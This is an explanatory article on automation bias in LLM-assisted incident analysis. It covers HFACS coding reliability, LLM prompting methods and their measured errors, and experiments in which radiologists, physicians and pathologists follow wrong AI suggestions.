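# Automation bias and expert final judgement in LLM-assisted causal and incident analysis

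## Incident analysis, coding schemes and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, where computers monitor the aircraft and recommend actions to pilots. The same problem now arises in incident analysis. Safety teams, hospitals, security analysts and maintainers of incident databases use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and produce text, to review incident reports and propose causes, classification codes and attributions. Attributions are claims that an incident is due to a particular cause, person, organisation or system. An expert then accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion, and so formally makes the final judgement on what goes into the record.

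### From narrative to recommendation

An incident report is a written account of an accident, near miss, failure or harmful event, usually with a free-text narrative. The analyst first reconstructs what happened and in what order, using the narrative and any other available evidence, such as logs, photographs, interviews and maintenance records. The analyst then identifies contributing factors, which are the conditions and actions that helped cause the incident, and gives each a code from a coding scheme, a fixed list of categories with definitions. Finally, the analyst makes recommendations, which should address these factors.

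Irshad and Walsh (2024), in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, separate a human error from the conditions that produced it. For example, a pilot may fail to perceive a signal because of fatigue or poor attention, which a designer can do something about. Databases often lack some of this information. Irshad and Walsh, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, downloaded 6,501 US aviation investigation reports and had to drop about 41% of them because the probable cause field was blank. The thousands that remain are too many to read by hand, which is much of the appeal of automated tools.

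Few people will go back to a given incident narrative. They will look at the codes, because codes can be compiled into statistics. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, wanted to use accident codes to track which kinds of human failure lead to accidents, direct research money and safety programmes accordingly, and check afterwards whether a programme worked. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, warned that if the codes miss the real causes, manpower and funds go to the wrong place.

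Codes also affect the people involved in an incident. Shappell and Wiegmann define a violation as "willful disregard" for the rules, so an analyst who enters that code makes a claim about someone's intent. The scheme's stated goal is to understand causes, not to attribute blame, according to the reference article *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. But an employer, a regulator or a claimant's lawyer who obtains the record may read it for another purpose.

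### HFACS and an invented report

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, HFACS for short, grew out of more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, and its developers later refined it with data from other military services and civil agencies. Its structure comes from the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In that model an accident has active failures close to the event and latent failures further back, which can lie dormant for weeks or longer. HFACS sorts both into four levels:

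- Unsafe acts are either errors (skill-based, decision or perceptual) or violations. A routine violation is a habit that those in charge tolerate; an exceptional one is out of character and has no such tolerance behind it.
- Preconditions for unsafe acts include mental fatigue, illness and poor coordination within a crew.
- Unsafe supervision covers inadequate oversight, operations planned in a way that puts people at undue risk, known problems left alone, and rule-breaking by supervisors.
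- Organisational influences are the management of staff, money and equipment, the working climate, and the procedures and tempo of everyday operations.

The following report is invented.

> A mechanic refitted an engine access panel at 04:50, on the last of five consecutive night shifts. The task card requires a torque check on each fastener, and the mechanic had ticked that box. At 07:15 the day crew found three fasteners loose. The mechanic did not remember skipping the check and said that on nights "most of us tick the card at the end". The shift supervisor was covering two hangars, as she had since a colleague left in March.

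Two competent analysts could code it like this:

| In the narrative | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked box, loose fasteners | Skill-based error: the mechanic forgot a checklist item | Routine violation: night crews tick the card whether or not they did the checks |
| Fifth night shift in a row | Adverse mental state: fatigue | Planned inappropriate operations: a roster that left too little rest |
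| Supervisor covering two hangars | Resource management: an unfilled post | Inadequate supervision: nobody was overseeing the work |

Both readings are defensible, because the five-sentence narrative does not establish whether the mechanic forgot the check or never meant to do it. The first choice also affects the later ones. Under Shappell and Wiegmann's rules, an analyst who finds a routine violation must look further up the supervisory chain for whoever is failing to enforce the rules, which gives the second analyst a reason to look for supervisory failures that the first does not have. Over a year of similar reports, the first analyst's statistics would point towards memory aids and recruitment, and the second's towards enforcement and rostering. A cautious analyst might enter all six codes to avoid choosing in a single report, but statistics compiled this way would not distinguish between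 causes.

### Why causal codes often have no answer key

No test can show whether the loose fasteners contributed to the incident, whereas a biopsy can sometimes show whether a radiologist read a scan correctly. When analysts name a contributing factor, they infer that the incident would have been less likely without it, and nobody can rerun the incident to check. Shappell and Wiegmann themselves hold that accidents do not have a single cause and that even naming a "primary" one is "fraught with problems". Researchers who want to score a coder or a tool therefore need a reference coding, a set of codes that they treat as correct, which is often the agreed opinion of a few experts.

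O'Connor measured how far other people share such opinions. He had 123 US Navy and Marine Corps aviators, all training as aviation safety officers, each code one of two real mishaps. They used the US Department of Defense's version of HFACS, which adds 147 fine-grained codes beneath the main categories. Of the 58 who coded the fixed-wing mishap, 77.6% selected "breakdown in visual scan" and exactly half selected "caution/warning ignored". To express agreement, O'Connor used a coefficient that compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answering would give:

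r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

The coefficient is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the answers look random. O'Connor set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement, which on a yes-or-no code requires roughly 89 out of 100 raters to give the same answer. The visual-scan code scored 0.29 and the ignored-warning code scored 0. No code that at least half the aviators selected reached 0.6 in either mishap.

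The aviators agreed much more on which codes to leave out. Of the codes that most of them rejected, 72% met the agreement threshold in the fixed-wing case and 88% in the helicopter case. Much of that agreement is easy, since a coder can discard dozens of codes at once when weather, illness and equipment failure plainly played no part. Two human-factors experts had also agreed on a reference coding, which contained 21 codes for the fixed-wing mishap. The aviators agreed with the experts significantly more often than chance on six of these codes and significantly less often than chance on eight. O'Connor attributes part of the problem to overlapping categories. For example, the scheme's definition of complacency includes "an attitude of overconfidence", but overconfidence has its own code.

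In contrast, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, found that coding was reliable, both between people and when the same people repeated it two weeks later. They asked 125 safety professionals who had just completed two-day HFACS workshops to classify 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents.

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, wrote that studies to date did not support calling HFACS reliable, and that the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground mishap because the Defense Department's version was unreliable. Scott Shappell, one of the scheme's two developers, replied that the framework was sound. He blamed poor results on modifications such as extra codes, on a lack of coder training, and on studies that made coders find the causal factors before classifying them.

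Much of the conflict comes from whether coders had to find the causal factors themselves or only classify them. Ergai and colleagues gave their coders factors that someone had already extracted, five for each of the 19 categories. An analyst or LLM tool working from a raw narrative has to find the factors as well as classify them, so O'Connor's figures are a better guide for incident analysis. They are probably pessimistic, though, because his aviators had two hours of hands-on practice with the scheme and worked alone from a written summary. A real Navy mishap board has at least five members and can draw on many more sources. Still, Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, also found low consensus in a working organisation, among military air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists.

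An LLM tool's suggestion that differs from the reference coding may be an error, or it may be what another competent analyst would have entered, and an error rate does not distinguish the two. The same problem affects the reviewers' error-detection rate, the share of wrong suggestions that they change or reject, which is meaningful only if somebody can establish which suggestions were wrong.

### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

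The early experiments used a task with clear right answers, whereas a suggestion has most room to influence an analyst when the evidence permits two answers. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details an experiment of this design. Eighty students kept a moving target centred, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an automated aid, and they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

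The aid gave no prompt on six of the events. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, and unaided students missed 0.18. Missing something because the tool did not flag it is an omission error. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a commission error. Across all 100 events, the aided group still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group.

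In the invented report, an analyst would make an error of commission by accepting the tool's code "skill-based error" without opening the interview notes, which show that the mechanic never does the check. An error of omission is harder to notice. If the tool proposes no code at the supervisory level, the analyst sees a shorter list but no wrong code to object to.

Skitka's students do not seem to have followed the aid out of blind faith, since they thought it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%. Alberdi (2009) objects to the common term "over-reliance", partly because it encourages people to try to fix such errors with training or new procedures. Several different mechanisms can cause these errors, and training does not address all of them.

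Complacency, a related idea, means that people monitoring a system detect its failures less well than they would if they were doing the task by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. An analyst who accepts the fiftieth code of the afternoon without checking it because the first forty-nine were fine is complacent. Another analyst may read every suggestion carefully and still show automation bias, by letting the suggestion replace the search for other causes. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. On their account, experts are susceptible as well as novices, and training does not easily remove either problem.

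Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on later judgement. In incident work, the anchor can be a colleague's note or the reporter's opinion in the opening line, as well as a machine's suggestion. Researchers can measure anchoring for numerical judgements. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes a common measure called the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. An analyst who rates severity at 2, sees a suggested 6 and settles on 4 has a weight of 0.5. Causal codes have no such scale, so anchoring might instead show up as a move to a neighbouring category, or as a search that never leaves the HFACS level of the suggested code.

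Automation bias has been studied well beyond aviation. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, systematically reviewed the research, focusing on healthcare. They proposed counting the cases in which a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that this happened at rates of 6% to 11% in the medical studies the review covered. Human-factors researchers had mostly linked the bias to people doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found it in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis, where checking the advice is complicated. Causal coding is much more like diagnosis than like watching gauges, so the medical evidence is relevant, although applying it to incident reports remains an inference. Fluent, confident text from a language model might strengthen the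 effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that the studies it identified had not tested directly.

### What final judgement requires

A click on a confirm button does not prove that the expert made the decision. For the decision to be their own, the expert needs the authority and time to depart from the LLM's suggestion, access to the evidence, and a real possibility of disagreeing.

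An analyst who needs a manager's approval to change a suggested code, but not to accept it, has authority only to accept it. Responsibility, as distinct from authority, does help. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. But holding an analyst responsible for a code she cannot change only shifts the blame to her. Adding a second person is not a reliable safeguard either, since two-person crews in a simulation cited by the same study were as prone to the bias as individuals.

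An analyst needs time to check anything. In the invented case, testing "routine violation" would mean calling the mechanic or pulling a month of night-shift task cards, and an analyst with forty reports to clear by evening won't do either. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on AI advice when they had less time.

The evidence has to be the original narrative, logs and interview notes. A summary from the tool that made the suggestion is not enough, because it is likely to omit whatever the tool overlooked. Access to the original evidence is necessary, but it does not ensure that analysts use it. Skitka's students followed faulty instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

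Finally, analysts must be able to disagree with a suggested code in practice. They need other codes to choose from, including one for "cannot be determined", and rejecting a suggestion should not take much more effort than accepting it. Software that requires a written justification for every change but none for an acceptance discourages disagreement. A low override rate, the share of all suggestions that reviewers change or reject, could then mean either that the suggestions were good or that reviewers had no practical way to object.

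## How a language model turns a report into proposed causes and codes

A reviewer usually sees a suggested code and a sentence or two of explanation. To produce these, an LLM tool has to pick out the relevant passages of the narrative, infer what contributed to the incident, choose codes from the coding scheme and write a rationale. Some tools do all of this in one request to the model and others use many. Either way, a mistake in an early step can affect the suggested code.

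### The steps, using the loose fasteners

The tool first assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives, from instructions, the codes with their definitions, the incident narrative and sometimes a few worked examples. The model then produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, with each piece depending on the prompt and on what the model has already written. It has no information about this hangar beyond the narrative, but it was trained on a huge amount of text, including many accounts of accidents and their usual causes. This training helps it interpret jargon and abbreviations. It can also lead the model to fill a gap in the narrative with whatever is typical of similar incidents.

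The model first extracts relevant passages from the report. In the invented report about the engine panel, these might cover the five night shifts, the ticked box and the mechanic's failure to remember skipping the check. Anyone can verify these passages by finding them in the report. The model then infers candidate factors from them, such as "fatigue" from the five night shifts, although nobody in the report mentions being tired. Next, it compares each factor with the code definitions, picks the closest code and writes a rationale. Finally, the software displays the results for review, and some tools include a confidence score. The following output is invented, like the report.

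| Passage | Inferred factor | Proposed code | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mechanic did not remember skipping the check" | Forgotten torque check | Skill-based error | The lack of recall points to a memory lapse in a routine task. |
| "the last of five consecutive night shifts" | Fatigue | Adverse mental state | Consecutive night shifts reduce alertness. |
| None | No second person inspected the panel | Inadequate supervision | An independent inspection would have caught the loose fasteners. |

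All three rows look sensible, but no passage in the report supports the third. Nothing in the narrative indicates whether a second person inspected the panel or whether the procedures required it. The table also leaves out the mechanic's remark that most of the night crew tick the card at the end, so a reviewer who reads only the table would miss the best evidence for a routine violation.

### HFACS as a series of questions

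Liu (2025), in *LLM-Driven Life-Cycle Accident Investigation in General Aviation*, used version 8.0 of the US Defense Department's HFACS to write a prompt with eleven yes-or-no questions about a pilot's account of an accident. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. A generic chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to think step by step and lets it choose the steps, whereas Liu's prompt specifies them. Liu and four colleagues also published the method as a journal article, *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* (2025).

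The first question is whether the person did, or failed to do, something that allowed the accident to happen. The next three ask whether this was a skill-based error, an error of judgement or a "known deviation", which is the name for a violation in this version. The other seven concern preconditions: the pilot's attention, state of mind and physical condition, the physical surroundings, the equipment, planning and communication, and training. For every "yes", the model must also supply the most applicable detailed code and a short reason. In Liu's notation, the output is

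Z = LLM(Q, I, T, D) = {(Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Rᵢ)}, for i = 1 to 11

where Q is the set of questions, I the instructions, T the narrative and D the HFACS definitions. For question i, A is the answer, C the code and R the reason. The final report lists the codes and reasons for the questions with a "yes".

When Liu put all eleven questions into one prompt, the model sometimes returned both an error and a known deviation, although the instructions made them mutually exclusive. A second version, HFACS-CoT+, therefore asks the model one question at a time, with only the definitions for that question. Ordinary code enforces the logic between the answers. Once the program has identified an unsafe act, it includes that act in each precondition question.

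Under this logic, the program counts a known deviation as a violation only if the model has answered "no" to both kinds of error. In the loose-fastener case, if the model answers "yes" to a skill-based error because the mechanic did not remember skipping the check, the program rules out a violation, and the reviewer would not see the second analyst's reading. The supervisor's two hangars would not come up either, because Liu left out the supervisory and organisational levels. Leaving them out is reasonable for general aviation, where many flights are private, but an airline or a hospital would have to change the questions.

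Liu's worked example is a pilot who flew wearing a medical boot because of an earlier injury. The boot kept him from braking fully, so on landing he asked a passenger to apply the brakes, and the aircraft veered off the runway into a ditch. The model's report includes a code for physical injury, which fits, and one for "physical overexertion", on the grounds that the injury reduced the pilot's performance. The narrative as Liu prints it describes no exertion. The report attributes the unsafe acts to skill-based errors in controlling the aircraft. A reviewer might well ask why it contains no error of judgement, since the pilot chose to fly in a boot that kept him from braking fully.

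### How well the questions worked

Liu tested the prompts on 835 general aviation accidents from the files of the US National Transportation Safety Board, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two human-factors experts had converted the Board's findings into HFACS codes, and these served as the reference coding. The main measures were precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the tool's codes that are in the reference coding, and recall is the share of the reference codes that the tool finds. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

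F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average F1 across ten categories, out of 100, was 38.6 for a basic prompt, 41.2 for "think step by step", 46.5 for the eleven questions in a single prompt and 51.3 for HFACS-CoT+. So the structure helped, but F1 varied widely between categories. The table shows six of the categories for HFACS-CoT+. The number of accidents in each category is calculated from Liu's published precision, recall and accuracy.

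| Category | Accidents with this code in the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 714 | 91 | 89 | 90 |
| Physical environment | 234 | 64 | 88 | 74 |
| Error of judgement | 313 | 47 | 92 | 62 |
| Planning and communication | 102 | 31 | 58 | 40 |
| Mental awareness (such as attention) | 73 | 21 | 71 | 33 |
| Known deviation | 17 | 100 | 18 | 30 |

The model's F1 of 90 for skill-based errors is lower than the 92 a tool would get by proposing that code every time, since about 86% of the accidents had it. The model proposed a mental awareness code in 242 accidents, and the reference coding agreed in 52 of them. It seems to readily attribute mistakes to lapses of attention, whether or not there is evidence of one. It proposed known deviations too rarely, finding only three out of 17. Liu suggests that witnesses are reluctant to report their own deliberate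 deviations, in which case the evidence would often be missing from the narrative.

Asking about each precondition separately gave better results. On half of the data, Liu merged the seven questions into one that asked whether any preconditions had led to the unsafe act. F1 fell from 66 to 49 for the pilot's condition and from 80 to 70 for the environment. Results also depended on the model. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" to everything, while llama-3-8b and qwen-turbo often returned codes that were redundant or did not exist in HFACS. Software can automatically reject a code that does not exist, but it cannot detect that a valid code does not fit the case.

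Liu also compared GPT-4o with human experts on 100 of the accidents. Both had only the witness narratives, whereas the Board's investigators had based their findings on much more evidence. GPT-4o's average F1 was marginally higher than the experts', with slightly better results on unsafe acts and environmental conditions and slightly worse results on the pilot's condition, planning and training. None of the 100 accidents involved a known deviation, so the comparison does not cover the category in which the model missed the most. The results suggest that experts who check a tool's codes against the narrative alone may not be much more accurate than the tool. Their advantage would have to come from other evidence, such as the interview notes and task cards in the fastener case.

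The scores and the comparison leave out the detailed codes, such as "physical overexertion". Liu did not score them because the accident records lacked the detail needed for a reference coding. A reviewer using such a tool would therefore see specific codes whose accuracy nobody has measured.

### Why accuracy falls from extraction to inference

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, a Swiss study from 2025, Denecke and Paula scored different parts of the task separately. They applied Gemma-2, a small Google model from 2024, to 10,063 reports from CIRRNET, the national database for critical incidents in Swiss healthcare. They ran the model on a laptop because incident reports contain sensitive data and many hospitals cannot run a large model themselves. They prompted it for an event category, a cause category and contributing factors,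 and instructed it to use only information from the text. They defined the cause as the primary reason for the event, and contributing factors as secondary elements that made it more likely or more severe.

One of the two researchers then checked the output for 100 reports:

| Output | Correct | Incorrect | Incomplete | Not in the report at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 90% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
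| Cause | 84% | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| Contributing factors | 72% | 17% | 2% | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives 92% for events, a small difference that does not change the pattern. If errors in the three outputs were independent, all three would be right in about 54% of reports (0.90 × 0.84 × 0.72). The true share could be higher, because difficult reports probably produce several errors at once, but it cannot exceed 72%.

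The reporter usually states the event. If a nurse writes that a patient received the wrong drug, the model only has to recognise and label this. The reporter may also state the cause, but often describes only what happened and leaves the reader to work out why. Contributing factors such as understaffing are even harder to identify, because that requires knowing what would have happened without them, and a short report seldom contains evidence of this. The model still produces an answer because it is prompted for one, and it can most easily construct that answer from typical causes of similar incidents.

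In one of Denecke and Paula's examples, a report stated that a patient had received oxycodone instead of Oxynorm, and ended with the words "Monitoring of the patient". The model listed two contributing factors, "Lack of Double-Check System" and "Inadequate Patient Monitoring". The report doesn't mention a missing double check, and the monitoring was presumably the staff's response to the error, which the model appears to have turned into a cause. Denecke and Paula describe the absence of double-checking as a recurring theme across the whole database. Swiss hospitals may well lack double checks, but at least some of the theme could come from the model. A factor that a reviewer fails to remove from individual reports can end up as a finding about the whole system.

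In another report, staff brought a patient to the operating theatre with jewellery, underwear and another patient's lab slip, after a department had signed a sheet confirming that everything was in order. The model gave "lack of attention to detail" as the cause and the incorrect items as the contributing factor, which only restates the event. It left out the signed sheet, much as the tool in the fastener example missed how the night crew filled in the task card.

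Some of the measured decline may reflect uncertainty about the right answer, which O'Connor's aviators also disagreed about. On the other hand, the Swiss figures might be too favourable. The researcher who checked the output judged the model's answers without first coding the reports independently, so anchoring could have influenced the results. A second researcher checked 20 of the 100 reports and agreed almost completely, but used the same procedure and so could have been anchored too.

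### Tools that can look for evidence

Engineers who run cloud services face a similar task when a failure spreads from one component to others. Here, an LLM can query records of what the system was doing as well as read a narrative. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *Grounded or Guessing?*, Riddell (2026) tested six LLMs on such failures in 48,000 simulated runs. Each model received a set of alerts and had to return a ranked list of possible root causes. In one set-up, the model alternated between reasoning, requesting information about a component and reading the result. In another, it planned first and then carried out the plan. In a third, it received all the information at once and had to give a diagnosis immediately.

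Riddell could score the models' answers and reasoning separately because the datasets recorded which faults engineers had introduced and where. Most incident analysts have no such answer key. Riddell and a separate LLM, working in parallel on samples of output, developed a list of 16 reasoning failures. Riddell then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to search for these failures in 3,073 records of the models' reasoning. Two people checked a sample of 30, with an agreement coefficient of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement).

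Several of the failures have direct equivalents in incident coding. A model may cite alerts that do not exist, claim a causal link that neither the alerts nor the map of the system supports, or fail to revise a hypothesis when later evidence contradicts it. Riddell's list also includes anchoring, in which the model settles on one hypothesis too early and neglects the alternatives. Giving a tool more evidence therefore does not guarantee that it will use that evidence well. Cloud records are also far more complete than most incident files.

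### Errors that a reviewer has to catch

An invented factor has no basis in the report, like the missing second inspection in the fastener example. Such inventions are common even with fairly recent models. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four models, GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 3 (all 2025), descriptions of 19 published radiotherapy incidents and asked each for a root cause analysis of every incident. Medical physicists who did not know which model had written each analysis found fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate information in 11% to 61% of the analyses, depending on the model. A reviewer can catch many inventions by looking in the report for the passage that supports each factor, which is easier if the tool has to quote it.

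Over-interpretation is harder to judge because the model draws on a real passage but infers too much from it. Night shifts cause fatigue, and the mechanic may well have been tired, but the report does not establish that fatigue played a part. A reviewer cannot simply reject everything that goes beyond the text, since some of it will be right. In the radiotherapy study, about 70% of the causes Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed matched the published expert analysis, but the physicists judged 92% correct. Many of the extra causes were apparently sound and had been omitted from the published analysis. However, the physicists were assessing fluent explanations of incidents they had not investigated, so some of the extra causes may only have sounded right. The incidents and their expert analyses were also public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

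A tool may identify a real factor but assign it to the wrong level, for example by coding an unfilled post as a mechanic's carelessness. In a separate study of patient safety investigations, Wang et al. compared four models on 1,338 contributing factors from 300 reports. Experts had labelled the factors in 12 categories. The best model was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers train on labelled examples instead of instructing with a prompt. It had an F1 of 63.6 out of 100 when pooled over all the factors, which gives common categories more weight. The best of the three text-generating models, Phi-2 from 2023, scored 54.9. BERT often misclassified "organization" factors as "person" factors.

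Human investigators may be part of the reason. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* examined 300 investigations and found that 47% of contributing-factor classifications were at the level of the person. A model that learns from records like these is trained on many examples of individual failings and relatively few of organisational ones. Riddell's list includes a similar technical error, in which a model attributes a fault to the component where a symptom appeared instead of the one where the fault began. In most incident reports, the equivalent of the component with the symptom is the person closest to the event.

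A model's list of proposed factors doesn't show which ones it missed. *Is LLM a reliable risk detector?* tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on 573 reports of medical incidents related to electronic records. The best models correctly extracted more than half of the risk factors that human analysts had found, so even a list with no incorrect items could omit a substantial share of them. Some omissions result from a tool's design. Liu's method, for example, has no questions for two of the HFACS levels. To find a missing factor, a reviewer has to read the report with the whole coding scheme in mind, which is much of the work the tool was meant to save.

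Finally, a wrong code can come with a plausible rationale. In Liu's format, the model gives its answer first, then the code and then the reason. Because a language model generates each word based on the preceding ones, it writes the reason to follow a choice it has already made. The reason may describe the evidence accurately without having played any part in that choice. Asking for the reason first would let it influence the choice, although the model could still write a persuasive argument for the wrong code. In the fastener example, the rationale "the lack of recall points to a memory lapse" sounds reasonable, but a mechanic who routinely ticks the card without doing the check would not remember skipping it either, so the same evidence fits both codes.

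## What a wrong suggestion does to an expert's judgement

To measure the effect of a wrong suggestion, researchers need cases whose right answer they already know. They can then plant errors among the suggestions and see how often people accept them. Incident reports rarely have a known right answer, so most of these experiments come from medicine. How far the results apply to causal coding depends mainly on what evidence the participants had and how the researchers decided that an answer was wrong.

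### Radiologists and a planted category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

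| Radiologists | Accuracy after a correct suggestion | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that had a wrong suggestion. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study did not measure how well the same people would have done alone. The difference in accuracy between images with correct and wrong suggestions combines help from the correct ones with harm from the wrong ones.

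*Augmentation or erosion* treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often wrong advice misleads them in a clinic. Real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The task resembles incident coding in that an expert examines the evidence and picks from a short list of defined categories. However, the radiologists had the whole image, while an analyst coding the loose fasteners has five sentences that fit two different codes, and so has less evidence to set against a wrong suggestion.

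In another experiment that the review describes, physicians received the same wrong advice but were told that it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A senior colleague's note in the file could therefore mislead an analyst as much as a tool's suggestion. But a tool can make the same mistake in every report that an organisation receives, whereas colleagues make different ones.

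A tool can also cause omission errors. The review includes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Unlike the experiment with planted categories, it compared the same people's performance with and without the tool, so the absence of helpful advice cannot explain the 32-point loss. A coding tool that proposes no supervisory factors could similarly cause analysts to miss them.

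### Physicians who could ignore the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025; published in NEJM AI in 2026) reports a trial of physicians who, unlike the radiologists, could choose whether to look at the suggestions. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

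Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians in the unmodified group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the flawed group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

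These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound recommendations. If both groups of physicians did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so those who looked at a flawed recommendation probably lost more than 28 points.

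*Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without eliminating it. The trial also had no group working without AI. The comparison group had unmodified recommendations for all six cases, so some of the 14 points could reflect the loss of this help. That part may be small, though, because in an earlier trial with 50 physicians, also covered in the review, those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%. The two trials used different cases and scoring methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

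This is the medical experiment closest to causal coding, because the physicians read a written account, weighed competing explanations and received advice in fluent prose. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, more than many analysts with a backlog could spend. They also had to ask for the advice, whereas a coding tool may put its suggestion directly into the form. Letting people ignore a suggestion does not seem to be enough protection, and researchers have since tested whether warnings about doubtful recommendations help.

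### Correct judgements that experts gave up

The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system that made its own errors. The 28 participants, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI's estimates. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second limit. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

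A laboratory needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of this threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert moved to the other side of the threshold to agree with it. These changes corrected an earlier mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38.

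On the threshold question, these switches did slightly more harm than good. Yet the average error of the experts' estimates fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Choosing between the codes "skill-based error" and "routine violation" is more like answering the threshold question than estimating a percentage, because a code cannot be nearly right. Numerical ratings, such as severity, could therefore become more accurate on average while the codes in the same records became less accurate.

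The 38 lost judgements are about 7% of the 560 estimates made with the AI, but that understates how often experts abandoned a correct judgement when the AI was wrong. In many cases, the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in a fifth of the cases, experts had at most 112 opportunities to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one, and they did so in at least a third of them.

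The 7% could also include changes the AI did not cause. An expert who estimates 27% one day might well estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. The study had no second unaided round to measure this variation, which could account for some of the corrections as well as some of the lost judgements.

Time pressure did not change the number of lost judgements, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown, but it raised their average error from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. With so few lost judgements in each group, the study could easily have missed a change in their frequency. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the countdown raised the weight on the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate from 0.57 to 0.50. A ten-second countdown differs from the pressure of a backlog, where an analyst can spend longer on one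 report by hurrying through the next.

Experts with more experience relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident during the AI-assisted round relied on it more, and average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. An analyst who feels sure of a code after seeing it suggested may therefore be sure partly because of the suggestion. To measure how often wrong suggestions lead analysts to abandon correct codes in incident analysis, a safety team would have to record the analysts' codes before the suggestions appeared and compare them with an accepted reference coding.

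### Labels without an agreed answer

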